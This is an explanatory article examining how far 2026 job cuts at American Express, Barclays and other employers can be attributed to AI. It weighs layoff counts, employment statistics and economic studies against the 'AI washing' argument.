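Sharon Graham, general secretary of the trade union Unite, accused Barclays of "using AI as an excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce". She called its approach short-sighted and said employers should train people to keep their jobs as technology changed the workplace. Unite said it was in urgent talks with the bank. Commenting on the cuts in general rather than on the accusation, a Barclays spokesperson told Cameron, "We are positioning Barclays for the future", and spoke of building the workforce and skills the bank needed.

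Graham and Venkatakrishnan agree that AI explains at most part of the cut. Graham accuses the bank of using AI as an excuse, but Venkatakrishnan's answer to reporters counts against that, because he could easily have given AI more of the credit. However, the written results gave AI more prominence than he did, and headlines such as Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) linked it to all 5,000 job cuts.

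Barclays's history supports Graham's suspicion better than anything its executives said in October. The bank cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Around the end of that year, when it was planning to cut 900 British jobs, a spokesperson told the trade publication Finextra that headcount was changing "as management layers are reduced" and as the bank improved its technology and automation. Le Caillec said nearly the same thing about American Express almost three years later. A bank can evidently cut this many jobs, and explain the cuts this way, without a recent breakthrough in AI.

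Barclays plans to employ fewer developers because AI makes them more productive, while American Express is using the time AI saves to work through its backlog of projects.

Cross also said better technology for customers had reduced calls to Barclays' call centres by 10% over the past year. American Express hasn't published a comparable figure. The Barclays figure covers customer-facing technology in general, so it doesn't isolate AI, but it is the kind of evidence that could show work is disappearing.

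### Banks were already shrinking

Grouping American Express with banks makes sense because both answer customers, check transactions, assess borrowers and write software. AI can do some of this work. Wells Fargo's executives say its software writes instant memos on borrowers' creditworthiness and reroutes or answers calls from credit card customers, according to The Star's *Job cuts driven by AI are rising on Wall Street* (2026). American Express's new voice agents are supposed to handle the same kind of calls.

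But the biggest US banks were also losing staff for ordinary reasons. The six largest had about 10,600 fewer employees at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of about 1% and the largest since 2016. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026) attributes this to executives trying to contain costs. In January 2024, Citigroup set a target of 20,000 job cuts by the end of 2026. Beautiful Public Data's *Finance Workers Fear the AI Layoff. The Numbers Disagree* reports that Citigroup's finance chief, Mark Mason, has since cited automation and AI-enabled systems. AI may well now be helping Citigroup reach a target it had already set.

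Lists of finance layoffs also include cuts with an obvious cause other than AI. EMARKETER's *Capital One joins finance industry layoff trend, sheds 1,100 Discover workers* put Block in the same trend as Capital One, which cut duplicate jobs after buying Discover.

In *It's not the AI, stupid*, a newsletter about AI in banking, Mousavizadeh and Ayles argue that banks under pressure from investors are using AI as a scapegoat. They say putting AI in the headline stops people from asking hard questions "about costs, growth and management". Antony Jenkins, a former chief executive of Barclays, makes a weaker claim. He told Fortune (2026) in June that he expected banks to adopt AI for single, narrow tasks over the coming years, not to run whole banks with AI agents. Jenkins now runs a company that sells banking software, a commercial interest that might be expected to make him more enthusiastic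 about AI.

Narrow uses of AI can eliminate call-centre jobs, but a few such uses seem less likely to explain a 5% cut spread across a whole company.

### Cuts made, planned and considered

The headline numbers also combine completed cuts with ones that may never happen. Barclays had already made 1,000 of its 5,000 cuts. Kroger's 3,000 are spread over three years. HSBC is reportedly considering up to 20,000 cuts over several years, which matches the "up to 10%" that Mousavizadeh and Ayles mention, but it could cut far fewer.

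The pace of job cuts affects how many people have to be laid off. Standard Chartered has until 2030 to cut its back-office staff by more than 15%, or a little over 3% a year, and could probably do much of that by not replacing people who leave. Block cut about 40% at once, far more than ordinary resignations could achieve. American Express has given no end date for its cuts.

Block, Meta, Kroger, Barclays and American Express together account for about 23,500 job cuts. Only Block and Barclays said that AI lets fewer people do the work. Block said this about its roughly 4,000 cuts, and Barclays said it about an unknown number of developers.

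## How far can cuts like this one be attributed to AI?

Most totals of AI-related layoffs in the US press come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave, such as a closure, economic conditions, restructuring or AI. The firm does not check these reasons, so its AI total counts the cuts that employers attribute to AI, whether or not AI now does the work.

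From January to September 2026, employers attributed 120,136 cuts to AI, about 21% of all the cuts they announced. They announced fewer cuts in October than in any October since 2023 (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years*). In November, total announced cuts rose 71% to 75,321, according to Challenger's own report (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts to AI, bringing the total for the year so far to 142,393, according to a Chinese news item (CFi.CN, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). Subtracting the November and January-to-September figures from that total leaves only about 1,265 for October.

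The table adds two months with large AI totals, May 2026 from CME Group (2026) and October 2025 from IndustryWeek's *Challenger Report* (2025).

| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| January–September 2026 | 573,195 | 120,136 | 21% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | about 1,265 | 3% |
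| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The job cuts Challenger counted under AI rose sixteenfold from October to November. AI's effect on work can't have grown that much in a month, but a few large employers can move the monthly figure. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble had just said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, a plan CFi.CN links to automation. If Challenger counted that plan under AI, Procter & Gamble probably accounted for more than half of the month's AI total, even though its deadline is four years away. CME Group advises caution with Challenger's reports, partly because they don't separate near-term layoffs from later ones.

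The yearly comparison is steadier but also needs care. AI-attributed cuts rose 160% from the first eleven months of 2025, when they came to about 55,000, while all announced cuts fell 41%. AI's share therefore rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because the total was smaller. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12% of the total. More than half of the fall in total cuts was in government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributed 293,753 cuts that year to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's programme to shrink the federal workforce.

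Even the full 142,393 cuts attributed to AI over eleven months make up only around 1% of all US layoffs in that time, since employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in a normal month. Other trackers don't provide a better count of AI-related cuts. Layoffs.fyi, a popular website, tracks cuts at technology companies, and the sites that compile WARN notices record where people lose their jobs but rarely why.

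### Did Challenger count American Express as an AI cut?

Challenger almost certainly did not attribute all 3,500 American Express job cuts to AI, because employers attributed only about 1,265 cuts to AI in all of October. The American Express cuts would be 8% of all the job cuts employers announced that month.

It may have counted only American Express's US job cuts. A proportionate US share would be about 1,200, which would just fit within its total for cuts attributed to AI. But that would leave fewer than 100 for all other US employers combined, in a month when Kroger mentioned technology in announcing 3,000 job cuts.

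Challenger is more likely to have classified the cut as restructuring than as AI-related. It already used the restructuring category in 2025, and that category matches what Squeri told analysts, whereas the AI reason came from Le Caillec's television interview. Alternatively, Challenger may have left the cut out, since American Express hasn't said how many of the jobs are in the United States. Either way, the best-known count of AI layoffs seems to omit a cut that several headlines tied to AI.

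### Why can the count be too high or too low?

An employer may overstate AI's role because investors prefer a story about technology to one about weak sales or too many staff. Or it may not mention AI because the subject angers employees, unions and customers. The contrast between executives' public remarks and their companies' New York layoff filings suggests that the explanation depends on the audience.

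Challenger's method also misses jobs that employers leave unfilled. If a call centre shrinks by 1,000 jobs through attrition because AI has shortened the calls, Challenger would record none of them, since the employer had nothing to announce.

Sorting by stated reason also attributes either all of a company's cuts to AI or none of them. The number of cuts caused by AI is the number of those jobs that would still exist without it. Suppose American Express would have cut 3,000 jobs anyway and cut another 500 because it expected to automate work. AI would then account for 500 of the 3,500, but a count by stated reason would probably show either zero or 3,500, depending on which executive Challenger quoted.

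Some employers may overstate AI's role in job cuts while others don't mention it. The two effects could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal in size. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast agree on a stricter standard, under which an employer citing AI should name the work it changes. American Express hasn't met this standard, because Le Caillec spoke of automating "processes" without naming one.

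### How many jobs are missing?

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, looked for the jobs that layoff counts leave out. Their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, compares US white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. If that trend had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual total of about 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people not being hired, rather than to layoffs.

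The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 than before, even without AI, for instance because more people were retiring, there would be no gap to attribute to AI. The 700,000 fall doesn't depend on an assumed trend, because it compares two actual counts.

However, the fall began in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023 only 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share of workers affected was probably higher, because large companies adopted AI sooner and employ more people. Even so, it is hard to see how AI could have started the decline, though it could have prolonged one that began for other reasons. The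 researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

A smaller finding in the same report is better evidence about AI because it compares industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the whole economy the share hardly changed. The fall in those industries was modest. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings, it would reduce their share to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

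### Is employment in finance falling?

Official figures for October are evidence against an AI effect in finance, where any effect on companies like American Express should appear. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led the month's job openings. Across the economy, the openings rate, which is vacancies as a share of filled and vacant jobs, reached 4.6%, up from a low of 4% in December 2025. Hiring and layoff rates held steady in the same month that American Express, Barclays and Kroger announced their cuts.

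However, more vacancies don't necessarily mean more hiring, because companies may be advertising for skills they can't find while they cut other posts. One good month also doesn't reverse three years of decline in office work. But a rise in finance vacancies would be surprising if AI were already cutting finance jobs on a large scale across the country.

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Low unemployment with little hiring is roughly what one would expect if companies were keeping their staff and taking on few new people. The figures would look much the same whether AI, interest rates or caution held back hiring.

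Payroll figures by industry can't separate those causes. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a review of the November numbers, lists automation, computers and the internet as forces that have moved jobs between industries over the years, and adds "now maybe AI". *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) argues that official payroll data don't support blaming ChatGPT for job losses in the information sector, which includes publishing, film and parts of the technology industry.

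### What happens when researchers compare occupations?

To better estimate AI's effect, economists compare occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with those where it can do few. Higher interest rates or a slow economy should affect both groups to some extent, so if the first group falls behind after AI arrives, AI becomes a more plausible cause.

The most prominent study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), followed millions of workers through June 2026 using payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It found no widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group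 would be at about 89.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The loss among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals or resignations, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where people use AI to help with tasks they still do themselves.

The gap has also grown from the 16% reported in an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which used data through September 2025. The pattern held when they excluded technology companies, and again when they accounted for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

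The paper also reports several results that weaken the case for attributing the gap to AI. The gap shrinks with controls for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The paper calls its findings early descriptive indicators and doesn't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found little sign of an effect. It used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study 22- to 25-year-olds who had left education with a bachelor's as their highest degree. It compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

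Graduate unemployment didn't spike in summer 2026, and it didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out. This broader rate was almost two percentage points higher, but it didn't increase significantly in 2026 either. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that can be done remotely. This matters for American Express because employers can often move remote jobs to another country.

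In a Census Bureau survey of businesses from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. Answers were similar for small and large firms. The information sector was the only one where fewer than 92% reported no change, so at least 92% of finance businesses must have reported no change.

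These answers still come from employers, but a business has less reason to impress anyone in a government survey than on an earnings call. The answers are rough, however. In the first round, two years earlier, more businesses reported that AI had changed their employment (5.4%) than were using it (about 5%). The survey also counts firms, not jobs, so a company that cut 5,000 jobs would count the same as one that added a single job.

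### Why do the studies disagree?

The disagreement extends beyond these examples. Fairlie and Wu cite four studies that found sizeable effects, including the ADP one, and four that found limited effects or favoured other explanations. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

A young person who fails to get a programming job and works in a restaurant instead lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100,000 graduates, 30,000 would normally have gone into exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall, the figure from the ADP study, would mean 5,700 fewer such jobs. If four-fifths of the graduates who missed out found other work, only 1,140 would be unemployed, adding 1.1 percentage points to the group's unemployment rate. A household survey with a limited number of recent graduates could easily miss that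 increase, so both results could be right.

The base years also differ. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years. If AI had already been reducing graduate hiring since 2023, their baseline would include some of its effect, and the change in 2026 would look smaller. The ADP study follows workers starting before generative AI spread, so it can detect a slow decline, but it may also pick up the effects of other changes after 2022.

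Education is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates in general would look like an AI effect in a comparison between occupations. That could be why the ADP gap shrinks after controlling for education. But AI may affect graduates because they do exposed work, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect being studied. Nobody has settled how much of the 19% is due to AI.

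None of the studies finds mass dismissals of experienced staff, and where they find losses, most come from young people not being hired. The American Express cut doesn't fit this pattern, because it targets managers, who are mostly experienced, and the company is paying severance. The company's freeze on the number of customer service representatives, which Squeri expects to turn into a fall through attrition, matches the ADP study's findings much more closely.

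### Are many AI layoffs really AI washing?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Fairlie and Wu quote him as saying that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, which benefit if the public doesn't blame them for unemployment, but others without that interest make the same argument, which relies on three kinds of evidence.

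The first alternative explanation is higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. This made it expensive to borrow for expansion, and white-collar employment started to fall during the same period. Interest rates explain the timing better than AI does, although the ADP gap remained when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors allowed for them. They are also a poor explanation for the American Express cut, since the company was growing and returning billions to shareholders when it announced the plan.

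Many companies also hired too many people during the recovery from the pandemic. American Express may have been one of them, since it added about 13,300 employees in 2022 alone. But its revenue then grew from about $53 billion in 2022 to $72 billion in 2025 while headcount stayed almost the same, so growth should have absorbed most of any excess. It could still have too many managers, because a hiring boom can add layers of management that remain unnecessary even as sales grow.

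The third kind of evidence is rehiring. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. This is a forecast, so it can't prove anything about past layoffs. The Swedish payments company Klarna resumed recruiting human agents in 2025, after promoting an AI assistant that it said did the work of 700 agents.

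Rehiring also isn't quite evidence of AI washing. If a company dismissed its call agents because it sincerely believed its software could answer calls, and then needed them back, it was overconfident but had given its real reason. Showing AI washing would require signs that the company had another reason at the time.

The main reply to the AI washing argument is that it's out of date. AI systems improved quickly during 2026, and more businesses used them. The Census measure of business AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then to about 18% when the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, which accounts for part of that last jump. Fairlie and Wu thought 2026 might be the first year when workplace use was widespread enough to affect graduates measurably. Andreessen's remark about what AI couldn't do also covers only the time before December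 2025, ten months before American Express announced its cut.

Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) also reported that more employers outside the technology industry linked cuts to automation in November. In a comment that Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reprinted from The Hill, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said consumer goods makers and insurers were now "tying AI and automation to long-term plans". Employers still attributed more of November's cuts to market and economic conditions (one-third) than to AI (28%).

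The reply rebuts the claim that AI can't be replacing work in late 2026, but it is weaker evidence that a particular company's AI has replaced the work of the people it is dismissing. A bank may have excellent models and still not have connected them to its disputes system. Long-term plans such as Procter & Gamble's also depend on what executives expect AI to do by 2030. Those expectations can cause layoffs whether or not they come true, and neither "AI took the jobs" nor "AI was an excuse" describes such layoffs very well.

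### What would settle the question at American Express?

National data can make an explanation more or less likely, but only the company's own figures could show which explanation is right. The table lists what each one predicts.

| What to check | AI already does the work | The cut prepares for automation | AI has little to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount by function | Falls now in service, disputes and programming | Managers leave first, and the teams below them shrink after the software arrives | Managers leave, and the teams below them don't shrink |
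| Customer contacts per person, including contractors | Already rising | Rises from 2027 or later | Roughly flat |
| Rehiring | Little | Few managers, but some people to build the software | Similar jobs return, perhaps with new titles |
| Work moved abroad or to contractors | Little | Little | Possibly a lot |

Customer contacts per employee can be misleading, even though it seems like the cleanest measure. Suppose 10,000 American Express representatives handle 50 million calls and messages a year, or 5,000 each. The company could end up with 8,000 representatives in four ways.

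| What changes | Contacts a year | Contacts per representative | Contacts per person, including contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers 10 million contacts by itself | 50 million | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| AI tools make representatives faster | 50 million | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| 2,000 contractors take over 10 million contacts | 50 million | 6,250 | 5,000 |
| Customers use the app and make contact less often | 40 million | 5,000 | 5,000 |

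The usual ratio rises by 25% in the first three cases, although AI plays no part in the third. Counting the contractors too separates outsourcing from automation. Readers could tell the first two cases apart only if the company published how many contacts AI resolves without a person and how many of those customers come back with the same problem. Without the second figure, a voice agent that ends calls without solving anything would look very productive.

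Headcount by function is just as useful and almost as hard to get, because the annual report doesn't give it. Researchers could estimate it from online résumés, as Ewens and Giroud did for company hierarchies, though staff in some countries and jobs are less likely to post one.

Rehiring shows up in public job advertisements, but some of those would only be to replace managers who resign. If the company has 13,000 managers, as in the example with six direct reports each, and 5% of them resign in a normal year, it will need to fill 650 posts to keep the number steady. Hundreds of advertisements for managers in 2027 would therefore be compatible with a permanent cut. The number of managers a year or two later and the size of their teams would be better evidence, because a company can change a manager's title more easily than it can hide who reports to whom.

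The annual report's split between US and foreign headcount is a first check for offshoring. If US headcount fell by 1,500, headcount abroad rose by 1,500, and similar job descriptions appeared in Gurugram, relocation would explain the American losses better than AI would. If headcount fell in both places, the cause would still be unclear, because the work could have gone to contractors, who aren't counted in either number.

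American Express could run the strongest test by repeating the ADP study on its own departments. It would compare departments that adopted AI early, such as card servicing, with departments of similar size that adopted it late or not at all. A general savings drive should cut jobs in both groups. If the early departments lost many more jobs, and lost them after adopting AI, then AI would be the better explanation.

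The explanations also take different amounts of time to test. If AI had already replaced the work, the service figures for late 2026 should show it. Le Caillec promised later automation but set no deadline for judging that promise. The end of 2028 would be fair, because the company would then have had two years to automate processes it says it has already simplified.
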